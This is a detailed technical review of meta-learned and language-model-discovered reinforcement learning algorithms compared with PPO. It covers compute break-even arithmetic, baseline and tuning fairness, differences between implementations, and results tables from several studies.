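As an invented example, suppose that meta-training takes 192 GPU-hours, a normal run takes 2, and the learned algorithm saves 20% of a normal run's compute but adds 5% in overhead. Each use then saves 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 GPU-hours, so it takes 640 runs to recover the compute used in meta-training. If the overhead is as large as the saving, no number of runs is enough.

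The size of the user's runs matters a great deal. The next table keeps the invented net saving of 15% and treats an hour on the user's hardware as equal in cost to an hour of the search:

| Search | Uses needed, 2-hour runs | Uses needed, 200-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | 640 | 7 |
| OPEN, four MinAtar games | 4,800 | 48 |
| Disco103 | 409,600 | 4,096 |
| VeLO | about 9.7 million | about 97,000 |

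LPO's inner runs took about 32 GPU-seconds each. At a 15% net saving, it would take about 143,000 runs of that size to recover the compute used in the search. The case for meta-training therefore depends on searching with small tasks and using the result on tasks that need much more compute, where the evidence of transfer is weakest.

For a search as cheap as LPO's, labour may cost more than computing. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the search would cost $384, which is probably less than a day's pay for an engineer who knows how to run it. C should therefore include the engineer's time.

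The hardest number to find is s, because studies of LPO and OPEN mostly compare final scores after equal experience, while the formula uses the number of steps needed to reach an equal score. If PPO never reaches the learned method's score, the formula doesn't apply, and the user has to decide how much the higher score is worth.

The saving can also become a loss on a different task. In Luo's tests, Disco103 learned faster than PPO on a large version of Catch but more slowly on the ordinary one.

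### Slower execution

The learned rule adds overhead to every step, so taking fewer steps also reduces the total overhead. If each step takes 1 + p times as long as normal, the learned rule saves time only if it cuts the number of steps by a fraction greater than p / (1 + p).

For OPEN's single-environment optimizers, p was between 0.30 and 0.64, so an agent would have to match Adam's result in at least 23% to 39% fewer steps to break even on time. The version for all four MinAtar games uses a larger network and took 41% to 88% longer than Adam, so it needs a reduction of 29% to 47%. More people could reuse this version, but it is slower than the single-environment ones. VeLO took 74% to 155% longer than Adam in the same tests.

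Better software can remove much of this overhead. *PyLO* (2025) describes a library that combines several stages of a learned optimizer's calculation into single GPU operations, cutting the overhead by 86% to 88% compared with a simple PyTorch version. If an optimizer doubled the time per step, an 87% cut would leave each step 13% slower, and the optimizer would need about 12% fewer steps to break even instead of 50% fewer. The library supports VeLO and another general-purpose optimizer, and its tests cover image recognition and language modelling, so OPEN or Disco103 would need similar work.

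Discovered Policy Optimisation avoids most of the problem by replacing LPO's network with a formula of a few arithmetic operations, so o is close to zero and almost any saving would exceed it. In a 2025 comparison of search methods, Goldie and colleagues tried to convert learned networks into formulas automatically. This worked for LPO, which has few inputs, but failed badly for a simplified OPEN without recurrent memory. They did not try it on the recurrent version, which would have needed a formula with more than 380 variables.

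### Saving trials instead of time

A learned rule could also pay for itself by needing less tuning. Suppose that a project normally needs n full-length trials to find good settings, and that the learned rule needs m trials. If both reach the same result and need the same number of steps, then:

projects needed = C / ( c(n − m(1 + o)) )

Suppose the search for a learned rule takes 192 GPU-hours (C = 192), each trial takes 2 GPU-hours (c = 2), and the rule adds 5% to the compute for each trial (o = 0.05). A rule that needs one trial instead of 15 saves 27.9 GPU-hours per project, so it recovers the GPU-hours used in the search after seven projects. If it still needs 10 trials, recovering them takes 22 projects. If it needs all 15, it never recovers them.

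Avoiding tuning was a large part of the case for *VeLO*, which Metz and colleagues presented as needing none. On their 83 test tasks, it usually beat a version of Adam tuned over 1,000 combinations of settings per task. If each run takes two hours, replacing 1,000 trials with one would save as much compute as VeLO's meta-training used after about 1,500 projects. If people would otherwise have run only 15 trials, it would take more than 100,000 projects. Metz and colleagues also tested a fixed list of ten settings for Adam-like optimizers, which did much better than tuning only the learning rate. Such a list gives users part of the benefit without a neural network.

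An independent test, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, disputed both the claimed speed and the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. It used four larger supervised tasks, including image classification and predicting ad clicks. VeLO must be told the planned number of training steps in advance, and the choice of this number mattered. On the advertising task, VeLO reached the training target only when the number was set to 75% of the actual steps, while on a task with graph data it did so only with the full number.

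VeLO also wasn't consistently better than five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings. After a fixed number of steps, its training loss was the lowest of the six on the graph task but more than twice Adam's on image classification. Where s is zero or negative, no amount of use can make up for the 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training. The four tasks differed more from VeLO's meta-training tasks than its developers' 83 test tasks did, but a general-purpose optimizer has to work on such tasks to attract enough users.

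In the OPEN study, Goldie and colleagues spent about 16 GPU-days on all the hyperparameter tuning, which covered several hand-designed optimizers and many environments. Meta-training OPEN for one environment took at least as long. OPEN did score higher than tuned Adam on some of the games, but someone who only wanted to avoid tuning on a single task would have used more compute by meta-training it.

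### Who bears the cost of a released rule

Once a rule is public, a new user can ignore the compute spent on meta-training it. Disco103's weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, so an engineer who downloads them can disregard the 122,880 core-hours and consider only whether the rule saves more time and compute than it takes to install and run. The break-even formula is for whoever decides whether to fund the next search, and it counts savings by all users. The best argument for large searches is that even a small advantage over PPO could justify the compute spent on Disco103 if enough people with large training runs adopted the rule.

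But each user still has to get the rule working. PPO's objective fits on one line, and an engineer can check by hand why an action became more likely. A fault in Disco103 is much harder to trace, as the indexing error in Luo's port showed. If a team spends 40 hours finding one, saving a few GPU-hours per run will take a long time to make up for it.

A change of library, network or simulator could also force a team to repeat the search, as the trouble with porting Discovered Policy Optimisation suggests. In the invented example, a rule needs 640 uses to break even. If code changes force a new search after every 500 uses, no search breaks even, however long the team continues.

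Searches that need less compute make this less of a problem. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) argued that the compute VeLO required made further improvement impractical, and they meta-trained their own optimizer in 24 GPU-hours. Its successor, Celo2, needed 4.5 GPU-hours. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports meta-training times between 3 hours 14 minutes and 6 hours 25 minutes for five designs on a single H100 GPU. Its tasks are so small that moving data takes much of the time, and a cheaper GPU would be nearly as fast.

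These searches train on fixed data, so they don't have to simulate an environment. The hypothetical net saving of 15% on two-hour runs would recover the search's 4.5 GPU-hours after 15 runs. But Celo2 only matched a tuned AdamW in the PPO tests, so s is near zero. If its 30% longer training time also applies there, o is near 0.3, and even a search this short never recovers the compute it used.

Language models are another way to find reinforcement learning algorithms with little compute, because they usually produce a candidate after testing only tens of algorithms, according to Goldie and colleagues' 2025 study.

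## How fair the comparisons with PPO are

Every estimate of what a learned method saves depends on which version of PPO the researchers compared it with. A weak baseline makes almost any search for a new method look worthwhile, and PPO can be weak for reasons unrelated to its formula.

### How much "PPO" varies

By 2017 researchers were warning that scores for algorithms of this type depended heavily on settings and chance. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a Google team built one program with more than 50 design choices as options and used it to train over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Giving the last layer of the policy network smaller starting weights raised the score on Humanoid by 66%, though papers rarely mention this choice. Normalising the value function was crucial on two robots but significantly hurt performance on a third. The team also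 found that performance suffered from clipping the value network's loss, which the original PPO code does but the 2017 PPO paper doesn't mention.

Popular software libraries still differ in such details. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five well-known PPO programs on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five agents per game. With three of the programs, half of the agents beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% with the other two.

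The three better programs looked equally good overall but differed significantly in nine games. In Atlantis, OpenAI's original code averaged about 2.1 million points and the other two about 0.9 million. The original code let an episode run past 108,000 frames, and when Hundal and colleagues imposed that limit, its average fell to about 850,000. Running without the limit had therefore more than doubled PPO's score, a gain that would look like a breakthrough if a learned rule had produced it. Imposing the limit removed the differences in three of the nine games, but the researchers could not explain those in the other six.

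Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of a much-cited 2017 study of the best settings for DDPG, another algorithm for simulated robots. They used a different DDPG program, and two of the three conclusions they checked no longer held.

*How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis, compares PPO with TD3 and SAC, two algorithms that reuse old experience, in three libraries. With the same settings everywhere, an algorithm's score sometimes differed significantly between libraries, but the ranking of the three algorithms mostly held, which is somewhat reassuring. The ranking did not hold when each library used its own default settings.

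Comparisons with PPO are easier to trust when both methods run in the same program. In the studies of LPO and OPEN, the researchers replaced one component and left the rest of the code unchanged. Disco103 needs a different kind of agent, so researchers can't compare it with PPO as cleanly.

### Measuring the dependence on tuning

A shared program doesn't make the settings fair. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure how much of an algorithm's score comes from tuning it separately for each task:

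sensitivity = average score with the best settings for each task − average score with the best single setting for all tasks

They first rescale the scores on each task so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. In an invented example, setting X scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, while setting Y scores 0.6 and 0.7. Using the best setting for each task gives an average of 0.8. The best single setting is Y, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.15.

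Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six common variants on five Brax robots. For each algorithm and robot, they ran 625 combinations of four settings (two learning rates, the entropy bonus and λ) 200 times each, for over 4.3 million runs in total. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling advantages raised both, and two of them raised sensitivity more than the score. Some apparent improvements to PPO may therefore depend heavily on per-task tuning.

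Which method wins can also depend on how many settings the researchers tune. Plain PPO and one of the rescaled versions swapped ranks as Adkins and colleagues tuned more of the four settings. Luo tuned only the learning rate when comparing PPO with Disco103, so tuning more settings might have changed the size of the gap or even which method did better.

The range of values tested also matters. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against a setting over a wide range. The setting is easy to choose if the curve is flat and hard to choose if the curve has a narrow peak. If the curve is still rising at the end of the range, the best value may lie outside it. The Adam baseline in the OPEN study had this problem in two games.

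No one appears to have published a sensitivity score for LPO, OPEN or DiscoRL, although anyone who has already searched over settings for several tasks can calculate one without further runs. The learned methods might score well. For example, Discovered Policy Optimisation has no clip range to tune, though it may need a more carefully chosen learning rate.

### Who gains when a learned rule inherits PPO's settings

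Lu and colleagues gave LPO and its closed form the settings that Brax's developers had chosen for PPO. One reviewer asked how the closed form would compare with PPO if both were fine-tuned. In *DPO Rebuttal*, the researchers answered that they could not say because they had not tuned the closed form. They expected tuning to improve it further, since it already beat a fine-tuned PPO while using PPO's settings.

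That reasoning works if PPO was already close to its best, but there are reasons to doubt that it was. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that many design decisions in Brax's PPO favor shorter wall-clock training time over learning from fewer steps. They also found that rescaling the baseline's advantages improved its performance on most tasks, so the original configuration had room for improvement.

Rescaling advantages may also change which other settings work best. Adkins and colleagues found in the same simulator that this kind of rescaling makes PPO more dependent on per-task tuning. Brax's developers had chosen their settings for code without rescaling, so the improved baseline may have needed a new search for settings, but none was done. How much a new search would have improved PPO's results is unknown.

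Meta-training also complicates the comparison because it is itself a kind of tuning. LPO's search kept adjusting the drift function to suit PPO's fixed settings for Ant. On that task, the advantage this gives LPO probably outweighs any benefit PPO gets from using its own settings.

The other seven Brax tasks use different settings from Ant, so a close fit to Ant's settings cannot fully explain LPO's success on them. LPO could also be closely fitted to Brax's code, which the disappointing port to MuJoCo makes more plausible. MinAtar provides the best evidence for LPO, because Lu and colleagues themselves tuned PPO on those games and the search that produced LPO never used them.

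Learned rules have settings too, and these can change the result as much as PPO's can. Luo found that on a 24×24 version of Catch, Disco103 learned faster than PPO with a learning rate of 0.01 but slower with 0.0003. At the lower rate, it needed about 500,000 steps to come close to its final score, roughly twice as many as PPO, though it finished at 0.995 compared with PPO's 0.974.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses identical settings for every candidate, including the policy network, optimizer and training loop. This is fair in one sense, because any difference in score comes from the update rule. But a learning rate that suits one rule may be far too high for another, so the test shows which rule works best in that particular set-up and doesn't show which would work best after tuning.

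The opposite danger is a baseline that barely works. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to revise hand-designed algorithms and compares the results with the researchers' own baselines. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the SAC baseline scored 5 and the revised version 1,825, an improvement of 363 times. The baseline had evidently not learned the task, so the ratio is little guide to how the new version would compare with a working SAC. The revised version's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,875. On a four-legged walking task, the baseline already scored 932 out of a possible 1,000, which left little room for improvement, and the gain was 0.9%. The two cases show how much a percentage improvement depends on the starting point.

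### A test that would settle the dispute

A fair test would try the same number of hyperparameter settings for PPO and Discovered Policy Optimisation, covering at least the learning rate, epochs, minibatches and entropy bonus. PPO's search would also include the clip range, and Discovered Policy Optimisation's could include the two constants in its formula. The researchers would choose the best single setting for each algorithm on one group of tasks, then train new agents on a different group used in neither the tuning nor LPO's meta-training. New agents are necessary because the best of 50 noisy results usually overstates how well its setting performs. A second comparison would tune both algorithms separately on every task.

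Researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure in several libraries, such as Brax and two of the better ones in the study by Hundal and colleagues. If the closed form beat PPO in all of them, its drift function would very likely be better than clipping. A win only in Brax would suggest that the search had adapted to Brax's code. If the lead disappeared once PPO was tuned, ordinary tuning could have produced most of the search's gain.

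The Brax part of the experiment would take about 71 GPU-hours, a little over a third of what LPO's meta-training used. This assumes 8,000 runs (two algorithms with 50 settings each, ten agents per setting and eight tasks) at the 32 GPU-seconds that each run took in LPO's search. The other programs would probably be slower, but a university group could still run the experiment.

This test ignores the compute used to find the learned rule, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to use the rule. A lab deciding whether to fund another search needs a different control. It could tune PPO on Ant with 21,500 runs, as many as the search for LPO used, then apply the resulting settings to the other tasks and check whether LPO still performs better.

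### What the learned methods were tested on

The reviewer who asked about tuning also wanted results on ProcGen, and said there were too few experiments to support the claims about generalisation. Lu and colleagues called this criticism unfair in their draft reply, because seven of their eight tasks had played no part in meta-training. That proportion is high for the field, but all eight tasks were short simulations in Brax, and most involved walking or running robots, so the seven unseen tasks were less varied than a reader might expect. The published paper adds MinAtar but not ProcGen.

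The next table shows where researchers have tested each method, including tests by other groups.

| Method | Meta-trained on | Other tasks tested | Main hand-designed opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO and its closed form | Ant | Seven other Brax tasks, four MinAtar games | PPO |
| Time-aware LPO | Space Invaders (MinAtar version) | Other MinAtar games, Brax | PPO |
| Learned mirror maps | Grid worlds, five small tasks or a hopping robot | Other tasks of the same kinds | Negative entropy |
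| Optim4RL | Small grid worlds, Catch or Brax robots | Brax, for the grid-world version | Adam |
| OPEN | MinAtar, Ant or grid worlds | Mazes, Craftax-Classic, other Brax robots, CartPole | Tuned Adam |
| VeLO | Supervised learning tasks | Ant, MinAtar | Adam, AdamW |
| Celo2 | Classification of tiny images | MinAtar | Tuned AdamW |
| LPG | Toy environments, mostly grid worlds | Atari, MinAtar | A2C |
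| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban | Published scores |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban, Catch, MinAtar, Deep Sea, Acrobot, LunarLander | MuZero, PPO, A2C, DQN |
| GREMLIN | 16 random games | Four new random games, Acrobot, LunarLander, four Atari games | DQN |

None of these tests used a real robot. Real machines have delays, worn parts and sensors that drift, and a failed experiment can break them. Only the drift functions, mirror maps and optimizers have published results on simulated robots with continuous movements.

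The comparisons also lack long continuous-control runs. LPO's search scored drift functions by the policy they produced after 30 million steps, and a run many times longer could favour a different one. The only relevant experiment on language models, the mirror-map search in *Beyond KL Divergence*, produced new maps and did not test any of the methods in the table.

Good performance on the training tasks can also come at the expense of other tasks. In their 2025 comparison of search methods, Goldie and colleagues meta-trained LPO's network on Ant and, separately, on MinAtar. On those environments it clearly beat small modifications of PPO that a language model had proposed, but on unfamiliar environments the modified versions of PPO did better. The tuning favoured the hand-designed side, because the researchers had tuned any settings in the PPO-like functions for each environment, including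 the unfamiliar ones. Some of PPO's apparent ability to generalise may therefore come from retuning.

### One search and a few agents

Most learned methods come from a single meta-training run. Goldie and colleagues did this in both of their studies and describe it as standard, citing the work on VeLO and Optim4RL among others. They also did not tune the settings of the search itself, which may have made the learned methods perform worse.

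A single search leaves out one source of uncertainty. Suppose that repeated searches would produce rules whose true average scores have a standard deviation of σ_rule, and that agents trained with any one rule have a standard deviation of σ_agent. If researchers run one search and train n agents with the result, the variance of their estimate of the method's typical score is

σ_rule² + σ_agent² / n

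Training more agents shrinks only the second term, σ_agent²/n. In a hypothetical case where σ_rule = 10, σ_agent = 20 and n = 16, the usual calculation, σ_agent/√n, gives a standard error of 5, but the true standard error is √(100 + 25), or about 11.

An engineer who downloads Disco103 will use that exact rule and doesn't need to know how other searches would have turned out. That matters to anyone who is planning a new search or who claims that an input or an architecture makes learned optimizers better. Goldie and colleagues repeated the search when they tested OPEN's inputs on a shortened Breakout, so this is possible if the task is small enough.

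The comparisons also often use few agents per task. Janssens cites advice to use at least 20 repetitions when comparing two algorithms, but could run only five. Gaspard also trained five agents per method on the human-designed games. Disco103's average on Seaquest was 52 points higher than DQN's, but the standard error of that difference is about 93, so the result is effectively a tie. Its 465-point lead on Qbert, with a standard error of about 215, is better evidence, but one of the five Disco103 agents scored 1,657, nearly twice the group's average.

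Averages over many tasks can also hide large differences on individual tasks. Hundal and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the three better PPO programs across all 56 games, but the scores for Atlantis differed by a factor of more than two. The interquartile mean that Oh and colleagues used for Atari can also hide failures. If it were applied to one score per game, a rule could fail completely on its 14 weakest games out of 57 without lowering its average. With an ordinary mean, one very high score can hide several small defeats. Goldie and colleagues published both kinds of average for OPEN, partly because its large lead in Asterix affected the ordinary mean so much.

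### Whether PPO was the right opponent

PPO is the obvious baseline for a new drift function, and a good one. In 2020, the Google team found that PPO's objective outperformed five alternatives on four of the five robots. After the team tuned each objective's own settings, PPO's objective still performed best on the two hardest robots.

Engineers can also choose algorithms other than PPO and meta-learned ones. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the physics and plans with it. The comparison covered 18 simulated control tasks, with six runs per algorithm. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions with the simulator, but PPO often produced a good policy in less real time because it can efficiently use many simulators running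 in parallel. The evidence on time is somewhat weaker, since those plots highlight the best of the six runs, while the plots by interaction show the average.

LPO's experiments simulated thousands of robots in parallel, the conditions in which PPO does best against SAC. Beating PPO there is an achievement, but Lu and colleagues also describe LPO and its closed form as state of the art, and they would have needed to compare them with SAC to support that claim.

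DQN is often harder to beat than PPO in games with a few discrete actions. It beat Disco103 on most of Gaspard's human-designed tasks and on Luo's tracking task. LPG did worse than even A2C on Atari.

Goldie and colleagues also tested OPEN beyond PPO by meta-training a version for PQN, a simplified relative of DQN. This version outperformed Adam by a wide margin over 64 runs. But they ran only one search, on one game, Asterix, where OPEN had also had its largest advantage with PPO.

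On a physical robot, every interaction takes real time and causes some wear, so an algorithm that needs few interactions is especially valuable. For that use, a learned method would have to beat SAC or TD-MPC2, but neither was a main baseline for any method in the table.

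## Algorithms proposed by language models

A language model proposed the modified versions of PPO that did better than LPO's network on unfamiliar environments. Evolution strategies and meta-gradients adjust a network's weights. Researchers can instead ask a language model to write a new loss or optimizer in a few lines of code, then test the code and ask for a better version. The resulting code is readable, and the search can need far fewer training runs.

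### The loop

1. The researchers describe the function they want, including its inputs and any rules it must obey. They add the code of a hand-designed example and the score it achieved.
2. The language model replies with its reasoning, a name and the code of a new function.
3. A program trains agents with that function and returns their score, or the error message if the code crashes.
4. The model proposes another function with the whole conversation so far as context. At the end, the researchers keep the function with the best score.

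Goldie and colleagues used this loop in their 2025 comparison of search methods. They adapted it from DiscoPOP, a 2024 system that discovers objectives for training language models on preferences. Their prompt for the drift function listed the mirror learning conditions, suggested building formulas from r − 1 or log r, and included PPO's clip as the example. The conditions were only instructions, so a proposed function could violate them, whereas LPO's architecture prevents this.

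Searches that use a language model to propose algorithms usually test tens of functions. Symbolic evolution, which makes random edits to a formula, also produces readable code, but it tested 30,000 functions in a single search for the optimizer Lion. A language model can succeed with fewer because its training data include much of the research on these algorithms, so more of its suggestions are plausible.

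### Language models against other search methods

Goldie and colleagues compared the loop with four alternatives. The first was ordinary meta-training of a neural network. Two others trained a second network, either the same size or half as wide, to copy the first network's outputs. The fourth fitted a formula to the first network's outputs. The language model in the loop was o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. Much stronger models have been released since.

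For most targets, the researchers ran one search on Brax's Ant and another on four MinAtar games. They then tested the results on ten environments: the four games, Ant, three other Brax robots, CartPole and Craftax-Classic. Each test used 16 agents.

| Target | Starting point for o3-mini | Result for o3-mini's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Drift function | PPO's clip | Worst in-distribution, best out-of-distribution |
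| Simple optimizer (gradient and running averages) | Plain gradient descent | Best in both |
| OPEN without recurrent memory | Plain gradient descent | Failed |
| OPEN with recurrent memory | Adam | Better than OPEN out-of-distribution |
| Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) | None available | Not tested |

Someone who wants a drift function that works on both familiar and new tasks might prefer a copied network. Copying LPO's network into another of the same size often improved generalisation slightly without hurting performance on the training tasks, and the copying needed no further experience in the environments.

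The LPG row shows a limit of the method, whose loop needs a decent algorithm to start from. The researchers knew of no hand-designed rule that used LPG's unlabelled predictions.

### The drift functions o3-mini wrote

The published conversation includes the function that won on Ant. PPO's clip scored 0.970. The model's first proposal crashed, and its corrected version scored 0.975. The next two proposals scored 0.941 and 0.630, and no later one beat the corrected version, so the winner was the first function that ran. Its recorded gain over PPO was about 0.6%.

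With ε = 0.2, as in the experiments, the winning formula is:

- for A > 0, drift = A·(log r − ε)² once log r is above ε
- for A < 0, drift = |A|·(log r + ε)² once log r is below −ε

Otherwise the drift is zero. The formula that won on MinAtar is quite different:

drift = max( 0, A·( x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2) ) ), with x = log r / ε

The factor that multiplies the advantage A is never negative, so when A is negative, the product is zero or less and the drift is zero. The function therefore does not limit how far an update can lower the probability of a bad action.

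The next table compares the slope of the objective under each function. A positive slope raises the action's probability, and PPO's slope is zero at every point shown:

| Advantage (A) | Ratio (r) | Discovered Policy Optimisation | o3-mini, Ant | o3-mini, MinAtar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.90 | −1.33 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.51 | −6.43 |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | +0.34 | +0.97 | −1 |
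| −1 | 0.3 | +2.10 | +5.69 | −1 |

The Ant function closely resembles the closed form of LPO. It weakens but does not remove the incentive to repeat good actions, and it restores probability to bad actions once their ratio falls below about 0.6. In two replies, o3-mini produced the main features that LPO's search had needed thousands of runs to find. It may not have found them independently, because its training data could have contained both Discovered Policy Optimisation, public since 2022, and the rollback idea, public since 2020.

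The MinAtar function does the reverse, pulling good actions back once their ratio passes about 1.19 and leaving bad ones unrestrained. Goldie and colleagues describe the two proposals as very similar to each other and related to PPO, and they attribute the good out-of-distribution results to this closeness to PPO. The formulas are less alike than that description suggests, because they treat bad actions in opposite ways. Since both still generalised well, the tuning in each test environment may partly explain the results.

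### Optimizers and the learning rate

Per-environment tuning mattered even more for optimizers. The proposals for the simple optimizer included a learning rate, which Goldie and colleagues set to the value that worked best for plain gradient descent in each environment. These values ranged from 0.00025 on CartPole to 1.17 on MinAtar's Space Invaders, a factor of more than 4,000. The meta-trained network had no such setting and had to produce steps of a suitable size by itself. The language model's win therefore depended on trial runs in the test environments, which are often practical in a simulator but perhaps not on a real robot.

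The winning code was also simple. On Ant, it added the current gradient to a blend of two running averages, then multiplied the sum by 1.05 if the gradient and the blend had the same sign and by 0.95 otherwise. This is a small variation on gradient descent with momentum.

o3-mini failed to propose a good algorithm using OPEN's longer list of inputs. Many proposals crashed even though the prompt gave the shape and range of every input, and the best ones performed very poorly. One possible reason appears in the code for Ant, which multiplies each update by one minus the depth of the parameter's layer. The prompt defines depth as 1 in the final layer, so the update there is always zero and the layer never learns. The code also divides by a neuron's dormancy score plus 0.0000001, which would turn a little added noise into enormous random changes for a dormant neuron.

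When the search started from Adam, the model's smaller changes worked better. Its best proposal came early in the search. It combined Adam with a correction from RAdam, an existing variant, and used a parameter's depth to choose between fast and slow running averages. Later proposals that used more of OPEN's inputs performed much worse. Goldie and colleagues concluded that language models suit functions with a few easily understood inputs, a good starting point and the chance to tune, and that meta-trained networks remain the practical choice when there are many inputs.

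### Searching for complete update rules

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (March 2026) gave the models far more freedom, letting GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write whole learning procedures in Python. Only the policy network, the Adam optimizer, the training loop and the amount of experience stayed fixed. To force the models away from known methods, the prompts banned value functions learned from later predictions, policy gradients, advantages and probability ratios, which rules out nearly everything in PPO.

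The search kept a population of programs. In 65% of cases the model rewrote one major part of a program, and in the rest it combined two programs. For the second of the two, the search favoured programs that scored well but had different code from the first. The search then used each new program to train five agents on each of five tasks, or 25 agents in all.

One search took ten generations of about 30 hours each on four A100 GPUs, or roughly 1,200 GPU-hours. That is about six times LPO's total, on newer chips. Searches that use a language model can therefore still require a lot of compute, because although the number of candidates may be small, testing each one properly takes many training runs.

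GPT-5.2's best programs reached 0.65 and 0.69 in two searches, where 1 is the reference score for good performance. Claude's reached only 0.37 to 0.47, and the researchers dropped them. The two GPT-5.2 programs are CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP. Both learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. CG-FPD uses this model to simulate short action sequences, finds the most promising ones, and trains the policy to copy their first actions. DF-CWP-CP adjusts the policy by differentiating through simulated sequences, giving less weight to predictions it estimates are unreliable.

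The researchers compared both with PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC on ten tasks. All the methods that apply to CartPole and Inverted Pendulum got perfect scores there. The others are in the table below, where higher is better and the fourth column gives DQN's score for discrete actions or SAC's for continuous ones:

| Task | In the search? | PPO | DQN or SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
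| LunarLander | Yes | 246.6 | 250.1 | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128.1 | −147.8 | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −63.5 | −61.9 | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | No | −3.15 | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | No | 95.0 | 87.8 | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

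Each new algorithm beat PPO on four tasks and lost on four. SAC did better than both on four of the five continuous tasks in the table. The large gain on Swimmer, which the search did not use, is the best sign that the new rules can do something the standard ones do not. PPO and SAC have the same average and spread on Pusher, so one of those entries may be a mistake.

Even this draw probably overstates how well the new algorithms perform. After the search, GPT-5.2's programs received further tuning, with separate trials in each environment, and the paper describes no similar tuning for PPO. The scores also come from the best checkpoint in each run, which hides the fact that the new algorithms often reached a good policy and then lost it. An engineer can save the best checkpoint too, but an algorithm that keeps losing its progress is harder to use.

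### Revising PPO part by part

*RLDISCOVER* (October 2026) starts from working code for PPO, SAC or DQN and lets a language model revise five parts of it: how the agent encodes observations, the targets for its value predictions, the loss for those predictions, the policy's loss, and an exploration bonus. The paper does not name the language model.

At first the model changes one part at a time, and the search favours parts where earlier changes helped. The model then revises several parts together, using a prompt that includes notes on what has worked so far. Each search has a budget of 240 candidates. Most get a single run of 50,000 steps, promising ones get two runs of 200,000 steps, and five finalists get three runs of a million steps. On walking tasks with SAC, this took about 87 GPU-hours per search, compared with an estimated 1,330 for fully training every candidate. Because the first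 runs are short, the search can discard a good algorithm that learns slowly at first.

All five searches that began with PPO ended with a higher score:

| Task | PPO at the start | Revised PPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,920 | 3,526 | 84% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,724 | 4,234 | 146% |
| Ant | 776 | 2,789 | 259% |
| Walker2d | 4,023 | 4,440 | 10% |
| Humanoid | 607 | 809 | 33% |

These gains are much larger than any shown for LPO, but the starting PPO was weak. The researchers used settings from SAC without adjusting them for PPO, and warn that the scores are not comparable with published ones.

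In *RLDISCOVER*'s experiments with SAC, the gain depended heavily on the starting code. Across 17 tasks, the median gain over the researchers' own SAC was 39.8%. On nine of those tasks, they also started from respected public versions, and the median gain fell to 2.6%. Six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined spread between runs. On HalfCheetah, the search raised the score of the researchers' own SAC from 5,094 to 9,054, but the public version had scored 11,002 before any search. *RLDISCOVER* has no such test for PPO, so much of the improvement in the table could come from fixing a poor baseline.

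Having language models revise PPO seems to have worked better than forbidding them to use its ideas. On HalfCheetah, with a million steps in both studies, the revised PPO scored 4,234 and CG-FPD scored 2,408, even though CG-FPD's score comes from its best checkpoints. The two programs differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

The staged search may not be necessary for PPO. A simpler version that fully trained every candidate, and so could test only about 43, scored higher on both PPO tasks tested. Over three searches per task, its average score as a fraction of a reference score was 0.88 on Hopper and 0.27 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.85 and 0.20 for the staged search.

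The revised programs can also transfer to new tasks. The researchers tested four SAC programs, each on eight walking or running tasks it had not been evolved on. Three beat the original SAC, again the researchers' weaker version, on six or seven of the eight tasks, and the fourth beat it on only two. The fourth program's schedules used fixed step numbers, while one program that transferred well used the fraction of training completed.

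### How often the proposals work

Reporting only a method's best discoveries gives little evidence of how reliable it is. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured reliability with DiscoGen, which generates algorithm design tasks in 14 areas of machine learning. Each task specifies which parts of the code a language model may rewrite, the problems it can experiment on, and hidden problems for the final test. For PPO-style reinforcement learning, the six editable parts are the loss, network, optimizer, training loop, learning target and activation function. With 13 environments and other options, this area alone allows about 1.8 billion tasks.

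Three open-weight models worked through a fixed selection of these tasks, three times each. They acted as agents, which means they could read files, run code and decide when to submit. The ratings in the next table use the Elo system from chess, with standard hand-designed code as one of the players:

| Player | Valid submissions, one part editable | Valid submissions, all parts editable | Overall rating on hidden problems |
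|---|---|---|---|
| Standard code | – | – | 1,144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 931 |
| Devstral2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 928 |

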